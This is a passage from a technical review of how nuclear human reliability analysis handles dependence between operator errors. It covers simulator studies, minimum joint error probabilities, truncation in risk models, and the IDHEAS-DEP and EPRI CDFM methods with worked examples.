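| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | .25 | .33 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | .06 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 1 | .13 | .53 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | .13 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 1 | .13 | .50 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 1 | .33 | .20 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | .33 | .25 | 25% |

All eight estimates are above THERP's weight for moderate dependence, which is about 14%. If these estimates were typical of control rooms, Blackman and Boring would be wrong to tell analysts not to expect dependence often. THERP's formulas cover only dependence on the immediately preceding task, but some of these pairs are far apart in the procedure. For example, six of the other selected actions come between steps 4.1 and 8.4.

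### One to five failures per pair

Each run involved a different student. Only runs in which the first action failed provide information about the conditional probability, and each pair had one to five such runs.

Only one student failed step 4.4.1, and that student also failed step 4.4.2, which gives the 100%. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional probability runs from .025 to 1, so even low dependence is possible. Of the five students who failed step 8.4, one also failed step 8.7.1, and the interval runs from .005 to .72. Steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 provide the best evidence for strong dependence. The same two students failed both, and the interval starts at .16, slightly above moderate dependence.

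Yang and Park conclude from the wide spread of the estimates that no single level can represent the dependence between actions, but chance could produce the same spread. Across the eight pairs, about 10 of roughly 24 first failures were followed by a second failure. If every pair had a conditional probability of about .4, samples this small would often give estimates as far apart as .2 and 1. Even .4 may be too high, because all eight examples include at least one joint failure, and pairs without any would lower the average.

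The table's arithmetic is also slightly inconsistent. The failure rate of .25 for step 4.1 appears to be 4 failures among 16 students, but only 15 runs count towards its pairing with step 8.4. The table's 53% is 2/15 divided by 4/16. The true fraction must be 2/4 (50%) or 2/3 (67%).

### Which basic error probability to use

Yang and Park set N to SPAR-H's standard .001 for every action, because they assumed that dependence had already affected the failure rates they observed. Those rates were between 6% and 33% for the first step in each pair. Using .001 instead makes a large difference, because the formula then attributes almost every joint failure to dependence. Step 8.4, for example, failed in a third of the runs. If N is .33, the weight for the first pair falls from 53% to

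(.533 − .333)/(1 − .333) = .30.

The weight for steps 8.4 and 8.7.1 also falls, from 20% to at most 14%, because step 8.7.1 failed at least once in 15 runs and so has an observed failure rate of at least .067. If it failed three times, the weight is zero.

A failure rate of .001 isn't believable for these students. A quarter of them failed step 4.1, and none of the other actions can have influenced that result because step 4.1 is the first of the 11. The concern about observed rates is still reasonable, since a rate that dependence has already raised will make the weight look too small.

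In THERP's model, the weight equals the second action's failure rate after the first fails minus its failure rate after the first succeeds, so it can be estimated from the data without assuming a basic value. Five students failed step 8.4, two after failing step 4.1 and three after getting it right. Depending on which student is missing from the 15 runs, the difference is either .50 − .27 = .23 or .67 − .25 = .42. Both figures are well below 53%, but with so few students, a difference of either size could easily be due to chance.

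Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that failing step 4.1 makes step 8.4 harder. A student who never understood the simulator is likely to fail more steps than one who did, and this alone would make failures occur together. Licensed operators have all passed demanding training, so they probably differ less from one another than the students did. Weights estimated from students may therefore be too high for operators.

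### Six possible causes

Yang and Park also tried to explain why some pairs had higher weights than others. They recorded whether the two actions in each pair were the same or different in six respects, then fitted a linear regression to the estimated weights. The equation gives a weight of 94% when the actions match in all six. The next table shows how much each difference raises or lowers the weight.

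| What differs between the two actions | Change in estimated weight, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the display | −26 | .030 |
| Page of the paper procedure | −6 | .527 |
| Cognitive activity | +28 | .042 |
| Type of task | −40 | .008 |
| Type of component | +9 | .407 |
| Type of error | −22 | .036 |

The result for the display area fits the handbook's guidance that dependence falls with distance. Unexpectedly, pairs that combined different cognitive activities (gathering information, planning a response and carrying it out) had higher weights. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be successive phases of one piece of work, such as a diagnosis and the action based on it. That would agree with Whaley and Kelly's view that a mistaken understanding carries over into later actions.

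The eight published pairs don't show this pattern directly. The three with different cognitive activities have an average weight of 43%, and the five with the same activity average 61%. The positive effect must therefore come from the adjustment for the other factors or from pairs outside the table. One of the eight also appears to be misclassified, because it is coded as having the same cognitive activity even though step 4.1 is listed as execution and step 9.2 as response planning.

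The six factors account for 36.5% of the variation in the estimated weights (R-squared = .365). Yang and Park do not give the number of pairs, but their test statistics and p-values imply about 45. Each of the 11 actions would then appear in about eight pairs, and the same small group of students produced all the data. The pairs are not independent observations, so the true p-values are probably larger than those in the table. Three of the four significant results would also fail a standard correction for testing six factors at once.

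The equation can also give impossible answers, such as an estimated weight of 121.5% for two actions that differ only in cognitive activity. For steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, which differ only in display area, the equation gives 68%, but the counts gave 20%. An analyst can't yet use the equation to choose a dependence level.

Yang and Park acknowledge that they used few pairs from a single scenario, assumed the basic error probability and reduced each factor to two values. They are adding data. They also hope to find out whether THERP needs all five dependence levels, which these results can't show.

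### Is dependence a real phenomenon?

Mortenson and Boring (2021), in *Is Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis a Real Phenomenon?*, raised the possibility that dependence is only a theoretical concept, in which case there would be no effect to measure. Kim et al. (2022) cite the paper in saying that theoretical and empirical evidence is scarce, but also note that analysts consider dependence important.

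Ulrich, Boring and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory looked for such evidence in simulator logs from an earlier experiment comparing three kinds of computerised procedure (*Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*, 2023). The 27 participants used Rancor, the other simulator in the SHEEP programme. In the scenario, the reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators, and the participant has to diagnose the fault and shut the reactor down. Software compared each participant's control actions with the procedure and recorded 476 correct actions (118 of them out of order), 130 errors of commission and 186 omissions.

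Participants repeated the scenario up to three times in 20 minutes. After an error of commission in the first trial, another was four times as likely in the second trial and six times as likely in the third. Ulrich and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that dependence exists. However, they found no significant correlation between failing one procedure step and making an error on the next.

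THERP's guidelines would lead an analyst to expect the opposite, with dependence strongest between neighbouring tasks. One explanation is that participants had specific misconceptions. A person who misunderstands one control will misuse it in every trial but may handle the next control well. The error counts are consistent with this, because 70% of the errors of commission involved three controls, the two feedwater pumps and the bypass valve. If so, the first error is a sign of the misconception and doesn't cause the later ones.

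The lack of a significant correlation between steps is also weak evidence against THERP. When two actions have the same error rate, the correlation between their failures equals the dependence weight. The correlations were about .13 for errors of commission and .05 for omissions, close to THERP's weights for moderate and low dependence. The error rates weren't equal, so the comparison is rough, but the results don't rule out dependence of the size THERP assumes.

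Ulrich and colleagues suggest that a multiplier, such as the four or six they observed, may be more credible than THERP's fixed points. For a basic error probability of .01, multiplying by six gives .06, the same as low dependence. For .001, it gives .006, while low dependence gives .051. The two approaches therefore differ most for very reliable people, and the experiment has no data on them. A simple multiplier also fails when errors are common, because it can give a probability above 1. Six times the experiment's average error rate of .214, for example, is more than 1. Easterling's odds ratio avoids this problem.

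Ulrich and colleagues planned to introduce errors deliberately, first with students and then with licensed operators, to separate the effect of an error from the effect of a confused participant. If the experimenters assign the errors at random, differences in skill can't explain what happens afterwards. Ulrich and colleagues warn that forcing an error may change the conditions in other ways, so they also planned a third study in which people repeat a simple task hundreds of times and make their own errors. The medication-check simulations used a related design, with planted errors for a second nurse to find.

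Data from licensed crews would be more relevant to power plants, but crews are expensive and seldom fail. To estimate a conditional probability near .5 to within .1, researchers need about 100 first failures. That takes about 750 runs if the first action fails 13% of the time, as several actions did when students performed them, and 100,000 if it fails once in 1,000 runs.

Some researchers are trying to learn more from existing data. *Improving the Foundational Knowledge of Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis*, a University of Maryland dissertation, uses records of operator crews in a full-scope simulator to quantify a causal model without asking experts for probabilities. The NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to look for the effects of self-checking, peer-checking and automation by re-examining the SHEEP data, along with Korean data on licensed operators in full-scope simulators.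 The peer-checking data could be particularly useful because the handbook's figures for checkers rest mostly on judgement.

### What event reports can add

Reports of real events avoid the problem of using students, but analysts can rarely calculate conditional probabilities from them. An analyst needs to know how often the second action succeeded after the first had failed, and an error that someone promptly corrects may never be reported. Whaley and colleagues assigned no dependence levels in the HERA database because the reports were unsuitable for calculating them. They also didn't count errors as dependent when the only link between them was a shared cause, such as poor work processes. Swain and Guttmann would have counted those errors as dependent, so the two approaches could give different estimates of how common dependence is from the same records.

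The NRC's later database has the same limitation. The entries on dependence in the draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, are short narratives. In one, operators tested two systems at the same time with a single pump, which could not supply enough flow for both. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's coolant pressure, rose above its permitted limit. The entry explains how the two tests came to interfere, but not how often operators would make the same mistake. Xing and colleagues say that sources often lack the detail needed to judge how one failure changed the conditions for the next action. The NRC published the final version in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*.

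The draft gives one figure for how often people recover from errors. In a review of 17 human failures, mostly during plant outages, scheduled tests found nine and three were found by chance. The other five were discovered only when the plant needed the equipment. Xing and colleagues calculate a recovery rate of 12/17, or about .7, but the rate for scheduled tests alone is 9/17, or .53. Neither figure measures dependence, since a test may miss a fault simply because it doesn't exercise the affected part.

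Errors made before an accident may be easier to count, since one maintenance mistake can disable several similar components and leave physical evidence in each. The Nuclear Energy Agency has collected such cases from an international database of common-cause failures. The agency's *ICDE Topical Report* is intended partly to supply data for quantifying them, and notes that human reliability analyses typically omit many of the dependencies involved.

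## Lower limits on the joint probability of several human errors

THERP's weights limit how much any one extra action can reduce the estimated risk, but not how much a long chain of actions can. Suppose an accident damages the reactor core only if operators fail at four actions in a row, each with a basic error probability of .01. With low dependence between each action and the next, the probability that all four fail is

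.01 × .0595 × .0595 × .0595 = .0000021,

or about 2 in a million. This is some 200 times the result for independent errors, but each further action still divides the estimate by about 17. With five actions it falls to 1 in 8 million, and with six to 1 in 134 million.

No plant could collect enough data to check such low probabilities, and something the calculation leaves out, such as a serious error in the emergency procedures, may well be more likely. Many analysts therefore use a minimum joint probability for several human actions all failing, and go below it only with a justification, if at all.

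### From a prompt to a limit

In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann told analysts to reconsider the dependence level when the joint error probability of two tasks was so low that it "should be suspect", but they did not propose a lower limit. According to He and colleagues, the handbook's thresholds for suspicion are .000001 when one person checks another and .00001 when one person performs two related tasks. If two omissions are independent and each has the handbook's general probability of .003, their joint probability is .000009, just under the second threshold. Under low dependence, the joint probability could fall below that threshold only if the first task had an error probability below .0002. For pairs of tasks, the advice therefore applies mostly when analysts have assumed independence.

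In 2005 the NRC extended the idea of a lower limit to all the human failures in an accident sequence. In NUREG-1792, its guide to good practice, it suggested that their combined probability should not be below about .00001 "unless otherwise justified", because a random event such as a heart attack could prevent several actions at once, and analysts usually leave such events out. It added that the combined probability might need to be higher, depending on the individual values.

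The NRC's guide also allows weaker dependence than THERP does. According to the guide, low to moderate dependence should make a later error 3 to 10 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. If the factor is 3, the chance of failing all four actions in the example is .01 × .03³, or .00000027, about an eighth of THERP's figure. An analyst who follows this guidance will therefore reach the lower limit after fewer actions.

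The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, reported in *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) that people often read the NRC's figure as absolute, although the NRC may have meant it as a trigger for checking whether the analyst had overlooked some dependence. Many in the industry also believed that regulators expected them to apply it. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) adds that many later guidance documents repeated the suggestion, sometimes with the value relaxed to .000001.

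The regulator's questions can reinforce this reading. *Response to Request for Additional Information* quotes an exchange in which NRC staff told a utility that if it had used minimum values below .000001, it had to justify each joint probability below that figure. A risk model can contain more than a thousand combinations of human failures, so applying the floor is probably much easier than defending every exception.

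When the four-action example gives .000002, an analyst following Swain and Guttmann would ask whether low dependence was the right assumption. Moderate dependence would raise the estimate to about .000035. An analyst who found good reasons for low dependence would keep the original estimate. An analyst applying a fixed floor of .00001 would instead enter that value without learning anything about the actions. The floor is equivalent to a conditional error probability of .1 for each action after the first. This is between the values for low and moderate dependence, but nobody has judged that the actions are related in that way.

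### The limits compared

Barry Kirwan and colleagues proposed Britain's human performance limiting values to allow for failures that analysts cannot foresee. These values and the Swiss regulator's limits both appear in a list by He and colleagues. The table compares them with the American values.

| Source | Value | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Swain and Guttmann | 1 in 100,000 | Two related tasks by one person; a reason to reconsider the level |
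| Swain and Guttmann | 1 in 1 million | One person checking another; a reason to reconsider the level |
| NRC | 1 in 100,000 | All human failures in an accident sequence, unless justified |
| British limiting values | 1 in 10,000 | A single operator |
| British limiting values | 1 in 100,000 | A team of operators |
| British limiting values | 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million | Much longer timescales, such as over 12 hours, with justification |
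| Swiss regulator | 1 in 100,000 | Operators' responses within an accident sequence |
| Swiss regulator | 1 in 1 million | Sequences in which the emergency response team supports the operators |
| EPRI | 1 in 100,000 | Actions with low dependence |
| EPRI | 1 in 1 million | Actions with very low dependence |
| EPRI | None | Independent actions |

The agreement on 1 in 100,000 is weaker than it looks, because the values don't all limit the same thing and don't reflect a common body of data. According to He and colleagues, the British values are limits on joint probabilities, but EPRI understood them to apply to each function separately. On EPRI's reading, the joint probability of a team failing at two independent functions could be as low as 1 in 10 billion. Presley and colleagues say that neither 1 in 100,000 nor 1 in 1 million has a particular technical basis. Both have a history of use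 and happen to match common thresholds for decisions about risk.

EPRI's "very low" level is not one of THERP's five. For two ways of achieving the same function, it requires that

- enough time has passed for the plant's condition to show that the first action failed
- the procedures call for continuous monitoring and clearly direct operators to the alternative
- an independent member of the crew monitors the need for the second action
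- an alarm signals that need

If everything except the alarm is in place, dependence is low and the lower limit on the joint probability is ten times higher. EPRI offers no measurements showing that an alarm makes a tenfold difference.

Exempting independent actions is also odd, because a floor is meant to cover causes the analyst has not recognised, and those could affect actions that look independent. EPRI's defence is that the exemption requires more than an absence of known links. The actions must also serve different safety functions, be separated in time and have a successful action between them. That success is good evidence that the crew had regained a correct understanding of the plant, but weaker evidence against a hidden fault in a procedure that only the later action uses.

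An informal EPRI survey found no common practice among American utilities for setting a minimum joint probability. It received seven responses from six utilities, one of which answered separately for two plants. Three utilities had no minimum, although one of these ran sensitivity studies on values below 1 in 100 million. The others used minimums between .0000005 and .00001, often allowing lower values when the operators had more time. The two plants belonging to the same utility used different minimums for actions required within 12 hours, .000001 at one and .00001 at the other.

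### Combinations that the model discards

One argument for a floor is that it can help keep risk-modelling software from discarding important combinations of events too early. The software looks for combinations, such as a pipe break, a pump failure and two operator errors, that would together damage the core. There can be so many that it discards any whose estimated frequency is below a cut-off, a step called truncation. If the software treats the operator errors as independent at this stage, it may discard an important combination before the analyst has assessed dependence.

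Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014), in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, give an example with three human failures whose basic error probabilities are .01, .0001 and .01. If the failures are independent, their joint probability is .00000001. With dependence, the second has a conditional probability of .5 and the third .06, so the joint probability is .0003, which is 30,000 times as high. Suppose these failures are combined with an initiating event and equipment failures that occur together once in 100,000 years. Assuming independence, the estimated frequency of the whole combination is 1 in 10 trillion per year. A cut-off of 1 in a trillion per year would remove it, even though the correct estimate, which includes dependence, is 3,000 times the cut-off.

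The remedy is to set every human error probability to 1 before first solving the model, so that no combination is discarded because its human errors look unlikely. The analyst then assesses dependence in the remaining combinations and solves the model again with the resulting joint probabilities. In a model with 89 human failure events, the first solution produced about 1.6 million combinations of events, which contained 1,292 different combinations of human failures.

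Larger models can be impossible for the computer to solve this way. Grobbelaar and colleagues could not solve one with 160 human failure events, so they set the error probabilities to .1 and raised the cut-off tenfold, which still left 24,331 combinations of human failures. To speed up later runs, they reduce each starting value as far as possible while keeping the product at or above the correct joint probability. In the three-failure example, each could start at .067, because .067³ is about .0003.

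A floor can't replace this search, because applying it after truncation does not restore combinations the software has already removed. Presley and colleagues point out that even after finding a combination, an analyst may wrongly judge its failures to be independent, or divide one task into so many steps that the product of the failure probabilities becomes unreasonably small. The software may then discard the combination in the final run, so a reviewer will not see it. A floor would keep many such combinations in the results.

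Grobbelaar and colleagues consider a lower limit necessary without a detailed dependence analysis and generally unnecessary with one. Presley and colleagues are less confident in the detailed analyses. They report that the methods vary greatly in approach and quality across the industry, so a reviewer has reason to distrust a very low result.

### Causes outside the model

Even a careful analysis leaves out many causes of joint failure. A risk model usually assumes that the procedures are correct, the crew is well trained, the necessary instruments work and the training simulator behaves like the plant. It also treats a valve as either open or closed, although a half-closed valve might confuse operators more. Presley and colleagues list causes of dependence that these assumptions exclude, such as a wrong procedure, an unrepaired fault that managers have tolerated, or distractions that arrive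 faster than the crew can deal with them.

A review of 35 events at nuclear plants found that most involved between 6 and 12 small failures. None was significant individually, but their effects accumulated. This supports the view that real events involve failures beyond those in a typical model. The review doesn't give the probability that such problems will cause every action in a sequence to fail, because it looked only at cases where something had already gone wrong.

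The floor stands in for that unknown probability. It is similar to the share of items that every checker in a chain gets wrong. If an unidentified cause would make all the operator actions fail, however many there are, once in 100,000 accidents, then .00001 is the right limit for both four actions and six.

The NRC's heart-attack example doesn't justify that particular value. Suppose a crew has five members, each with a 1-in-500 chance of a heart attack in a given year. The chance that one of them has a heart attack during a ten-hour accident is 5 × 1/500 × 10/8,760, or about .00001. The heart attack would also have to make the rest of the crew fail at every action, so heart attacks alone would justify only a much lower floor. Organisational causes could justify a higher one. EPRI thought that failures on this scale would most likely come from a breakdown of the whole organisation, and nobody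 knows whether that would happen in 1 accident in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000.

### What a uniform floor distorts

With a floor of .00001, the four-, five- and six-action sequences in the opening example all get the same probability, so a plant gets no credit for adding a fifth or sixth opportunity to recover. Presley and colleagues object that the floor treats sequences with different amounts of protection as equal, and that plants use the rankings of these sequences to decide what to train operators for. The objection is strongest when the unidentified cause would not affect the extra action, for example because a different team performs it using different instruments. If the same cause would defeat all the actions, removing the floor would make the ranking misleading.

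Minimum values distort risk estimates most in the best-protected plants. EPRI expected them to be among the largest contributors to the estimated risk in some European plants that have an additional, separately protected set of safety systems. Analysts can't use a minimum value to find ways to make a plant safer, because it doesn't correspond to a cause that anyone could remove.

A floor can also make the model count the same cause more than once. In Presley and colleagues' example, core damage can follow an initiating event if operators fail at actions 1, 2 and 3, or at actions 1, 2 and 4. Both joint probabilities are below the floor of .00001, so the analyst raises each to .00001. The model then adds them as separate events, giving .00002. But if the floor represents a single heart attack that would cause both sets of failures, the total should be .00001. With 50 such combinations, the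 model could count the heart attack 50 times.

This fault comes from how analysts enter the floor, and they can avoid it. For alternative ways of performing one function, EPRI suggested giving the minimum-value event the same name wherever it appears, so that the software treats it as one event. EPRI (2026) has since proposed a separate joint event for dependence from unknown causes. Presley and colleagues also complain that computing time can rise sharply in some models when a floor keeps more combinations above the cut-off, even if the total risk hardly changes.

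The choice of lower limit has affected regulatory decisions. The NRC grades the significance of problems at plants by colour, based partly on the estimated risk. EPRI reports that using a limit of .00001 raised some findings about events during shutdown from very low risk to "white", the next grade up. During shutdown, safety often depends on operators, and a human error may have started the event.

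### Testing a decision against the floor

Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main risk model once the analyst has assessed dependence properly. The analyst then runs the model again with a floor of .00001 or .000001 on the joint probability of every combination of human failures, including those that truncation removed from the original results. If the plant still meets the criteria for the decision, the analyst records the result and stops.

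If it doesn't, the analyst identifies the accident scenarios responsible and describes in writing how each would unfold, including what the operators would see, how much time they would have and which plant practices should stop a shared cause from defeating them. The decision-maker can then accept the uncertainty or require an extra precaution. Presley and colleagues also consider some other approaches reasonable, such as keeping a floor in the main model and relaxing it for selected scenarios.

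Running the model with and without the floor shows how much the floor adds to the estimated risk, and it preserves the differences between designs in the main results. The written account is less convincing as a response to unknown causes, because it can show that a plant has defences against distraction or a mistaken diagnosis but can't rule out a cause that nobody has thought of.

EPRI had earlier suggested working in the opposite direction, by finding the joint probability at which the decision would change and asking whether that value is believable. Suppose an initiating event occurs once in 100 years, and the plant may accept core damage from it no more than once in a million years. If the four operator actions are the only remaining protection, the decision changes when their joint error probability reaches .0001. The analyst doesn't need to choose between 2 in a million and 1 in 100,000,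 because both are below that value. The analyst only needs to judge whether some shared cause could make all four actions fail as often as once in 10,000 initiating events.

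## Methods that model the causes of dependence

A minimum joint probability accounts for causes of joint failure that nobody has identified. With several newer methods, analysts try to identify the causes and calculate how much each one adds to the probability of joint failure. Unlike a dependence level, an analysis of causes can show whether a plant should rewrite a procedure, add an alarm or bring in another person. However, it needs many more numbers, and most of those still come from judgement.

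### IDHEAS-DEP: what the first failure changes

Analysts using SPAR-H look at what two actions have in common, whereas those using the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, work out what the first failure changes for the people attempting the second action. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes the procedure, which builds on a model in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021).

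The analyst starts with two human failure events from one accident sequence, puts them in order, and checks that no relevant success comes between them. The first step is to look for five relationships:

- the actions serve the same function or use the same or connected systems
- the actions, or the cues for them, come close together in time
- the same people perform both
- both take place in the same location, or under the same conditions, such as smoke
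- both follow the same procedure

If there are none, the analyst treats the actions as independent. Dependence is complete if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to recover from that failure before the second action. The analyst applies a screening analysis, a detailed analysis or both to all other pairs.

A relationship between two actions matters only if it gives the first failure a way to affect the second action. Kichline and colleagues distinguish three types of dependence. Dependence is consequential if the first failure changes the situation, for example by using up time. It is cognitive if a mistaken understanding carries over to the second action, and resource-sharing if the two actions compete for staff, tools, water or power.

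In the second step, the screening analysis, the analyst considers each combination of relationship and type and either gives a reason to dismiss it or rates its impact as low, medium or high. If there isn't enough information, the analyst rates it high. Each rating has a fixed value.

| Relationship | Effect of the first failure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions or systems | Cognitive: unfamiliar situation or wrong understanding | .05 | .1 | .3 |
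| Functions or systems | Consequential: harder task or less trusted information | .01 | .05 | .2 |
| Functions or systems | Resource-sharing: shortage of tools, water or power | .002 | .01 | .05 |
| Time | Consequential: less time for the second action | .001 | .01 | .1 |
| Time | Consequential: cue hidden or forgotten | .005 | .05 | .1 |
| Personnel | Cognitive: unfamiliar situation, wrong understanding or groupthink | .05 | .1 | .3 |
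| Personnel | Consequential: fatigue, stress or doing both tasks at once | .002 | .01 | .03 |
| Personnel | Resource-sharing: too few staff or weaker checking | .002 | .01 | .05 |
| Location | Consequential: heat, noise or poor visibility | .002 | .005 | .02 |
| Location | Consequential: distraction or interruption | .002 | .005 | .007 |
| Procedure | Cognitive: procedure confusing or misread | .005 | .05 | .35 |

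The rating for lost time depends on the ratio of time available to time needed. The impact is negligible when the ratio is above 4, .001 from 3 to 4, .01 from 2 to 3, and .1 from 1 to 2. Below 1, the second action is certain to fail. Because the impact changes in steps, a small change in the estimated time can change it tenfold.

If N is the basic error probability of the second action and d₁, d₂ and so on are the impact values, the conditional error probability is

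1 − (1 − N)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

This probabilistic sum treats the basic error and each impact as independent ways to fail, and gives the probability that at least one of them happens. If we set w = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…, the result is w + (1 − w)N, which has the same form as THERP's formula. But the analyst builds the dependence weight w from named causes instead of choosing one of five values, as in THERP. Rating all eleven rows low gives a weight of .125, slightly below moderate dependence.

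In the third step, the detailed analysis, the analyst recalculates the second action's error probability using IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's method for single actions. The method covers failures to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and coordinate between teams. The analyst adds performance shaping factors, or rates existing ones as worse, to reflect the effects of the first failure. The result is a new error probability and a list of the factors that raised it.

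### A reactor startup in 2020

One example that Kichline and colleagues work through is a real event from 19 August 2020, when operators were restarting a pressurised-water reactor. One of them withdrew control rods continuously for 45 seconds, and power rose much faster than the procedure allowed. Twelve people were in the control room, including managers who had come to observe, but nobody noticed before the reactor shut down automatically.

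To estimate how dangerous the event was, the analysts assumed that the automatic shutdown had failed. The crew would then have had three ways to control the reactor: shut it down manually, insert the control rods under the startup procedure, or add boron to the cooling water to absorb neutrons.

The second action has a basic error probability of .12. Most of this comes from a .07 chance of misunderstanding the situation and a .044 chance of making the wrong decision. All five relationships link the second action to the first, because the same team would perform both in the control room, under the same procedure, to control the same reactor, with cues 10 to 15 seconds apart.

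The screening analysis has three impacts of .05. Two are for unfamiliarity, because the crew hadn't trained to insert the rods when the automatic shutdown had failed. The analysts counted this once because the actions serve the same function and again because the same people perform them. The third is for a cue that the crew would have to look for. Two impacts of .002 cover distraction in the control room and the use of the same people for both tasks. All five impacts together give a weight of .146 and a conditional error probability of .25.

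The detailed analysis gives only .15. The analysts kept the unfamiliar situation as a factor in detecting the problem but dismissed the other effects. They now accepted that the cue for inserting the rods would stay visible for long enough, which they hadn't in the screening analysis, although nothing about the event had changed.

The analysts treated the first two failures as one preceding event when they assessed adding boron. The table compares their results with the conditional probabilities that two of THERP's dependence levels would give.

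| Method | Failure to insert the rods | Failure to add boron |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence | .12 | .0085 |
| IDHEAS-DEP, detailed | .15 | .0099 |
| IDHEAS-DEP, screening | .25 | .011 |
| THERP, low dependence | .16 | .058 |
| THERP, moderate dependence | .25 | .15 |

For the rods, the screening result is almost the same as moderate dependence, while the SPAR-H table would give complete dependence because the same crew acts twice in the same place within seconds. For the boron, even low dependence gives a figure more than five times the screening result. The analysts reasoned that a relief valve would open as the reactor heated up, giving the crew a strong new cue and about an hour to do a ten-minute job. They therefore left the crew's mistaken understanding out of this part of the calculation. This is plausible, but there is reason to doubt it, because they also report that groupthink about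 a faulty instrument was still evident in the organisation the next day.

### Shared conditions and the impact values

IDHEAS-DEP mainly covers direct dependence. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions as dependence if they would have existed even without the first failure. In the startup case, poor command and a lack of cross-checking affected all three actions, so the analysts included them in each action's basic error probability.

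This is sound for a past event, when inspectors can use plant logs and interviews to establish the conditions. Once the analyst knows that command was poor, the first failure adds no further evidence about it. In a general risk model, the analyst doesn't know how good a future crew's command will be, so a first failure would be a sign that it is poor. The warning leaves out that source of dependence, apart from the rule about faulty procedures. The boundary isn't entirely clear, however, because a shorter account, *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022), defines cognitive dependence partly by the expectation that whatever caused the first failure will also affect the second action.

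The impact values rest on judgement rather than on records of one failure following another. Eight experienced analysts from the NRC and EPRI tried the underlying model on six examples in a series of workshops. The project team then took error probabilities and multipliers from IDHEAS-ECA. Each member proposed low, medium and high values, and the team discussed the proposals until it reached a consensus.

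The team converted multipliers into impact values by assuming a basic error probability of .001, so a factor that makes errors five times as likely became .005. For a harder task with a basic error probability of .01, the same factor would add .04. The team acknowledged that this assumption could underestimate dependence for difficult tasks, but expected analysts to give such tasks medium or high ratings anyway.

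The probabilistic sum can also count one cause twice. The rows for functions and personnel both include an unfamiliar situation, with identical values. If the startup analysts had counted it once, the screening result would have been .21 instead of .25. A wrong understanding that rates high under functions, personnel and procedure has a combined weight of .68, although the largest single value is .35. The guidance tells analysts to check for double counting but gives no rule for deciding when two entries describe the same cause.

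The NRC invited public comment on the guidance in November 2025, four years after publishing it, with a deadline of 26 January 2026 (NRC, *Research Information Letter Report*, 2025). In *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-20929*, Joshi (2026), an independent researcher, argued that heavy reliance on expert judgement makes results inconsistent between analysts, and proposed estimating dependence with Bayesian networks and other machine-learning models. The consultation docket lists the guidance as NUREG-2258, but no report with that number appears in the NRC's *Publications Available in the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System (ADAMS)* (2026), a list last updated on 28 April.

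### CDFM: a separate event for each shared mechanism

EPRI finalised its Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) method in November 2025. According to Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, the usual search through a solved risk model can leave analysts with tens of thousands of combinations to examine. With CDFM, the analyst instead looks for shared mechanisms before solving the model.

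The analyst starts with the plant's risk model and the existing analysis of each human action, then groups actions that serve the same safety function or operate the same support system, such as a cooling-water supply. For each group, the analyst briefly describes how one mistake could make all the actions fail. The groups must be independent of one another, so the analyst may have to merge or redraw them.

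The analyst then adds an event for the shared mechanism to the risk model. An action fails if its own failure event happens or if the shared event happens. For two actions with separate failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a shared event with probability c, the joint error probability is

c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂.

The order of the actions makes no difference, and adding actions to the group never lowers the joint probability below c. The calculation has the same structure as the earlier example in which some faulty items get past every checker. One further event covers nearly all the operator actions after an accident begins. It represents causes that the analyst hasn't identified and serves as the floor.

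There are two ways to estimate c. The first is to use the lowest cognitive error probability in the group, where a cognitive error is a failure by the crew to recognise or decide what to do. This follows from the limit on joint probabilities, because a mistake that defeats every action can't be more likely than cognitive failure on the most reliable one. The analyst should use this method only if the actions' cognitive failures are similar and the original analyses are equally detailed. As a first check, the cognitive error probabilities should be within a factor of ten of one another.

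In the second, the analyst applies the plant's usual HRA method to the shared mechanism. If the result is negligible, the analyst uses a default probability for a crew working on the wrong problem. The default is 0.0005 when the crew has less than an hour to recover and 0.00005 when it has longer.

### Seven ways to protect a pump seal

Thornsbury and colleagues illustrate both approaches with the seals on the pumps that circulate water through a reactor. The seals can leak if they lose cooling, and the operators have seven actions that help prevent this.

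| Action | Minutes available | Cognitive error probability | Total error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps (late) | 30 | .00014 | .00057 |
| Start a cooling-tower fan | 30 | .00044 | .00093 |
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps (early) | 16 | .0014 | .0018 |
| Start a standby cooling-water pump | 13 | .0020 | .0037 |
| Start another charging pump | 10 | .027 | .035 |
| Switch the charging pump to another tank | 10 | .027 | .035 |
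| Open a backup charging path | 10 | .027 | .035 |

The charging pumps supply water to the seals. The grouping already involves judgement. The cooling-tower fan affects the seals only indirectly, but the analysts included it because it had no closer connection to any other human action in the model.

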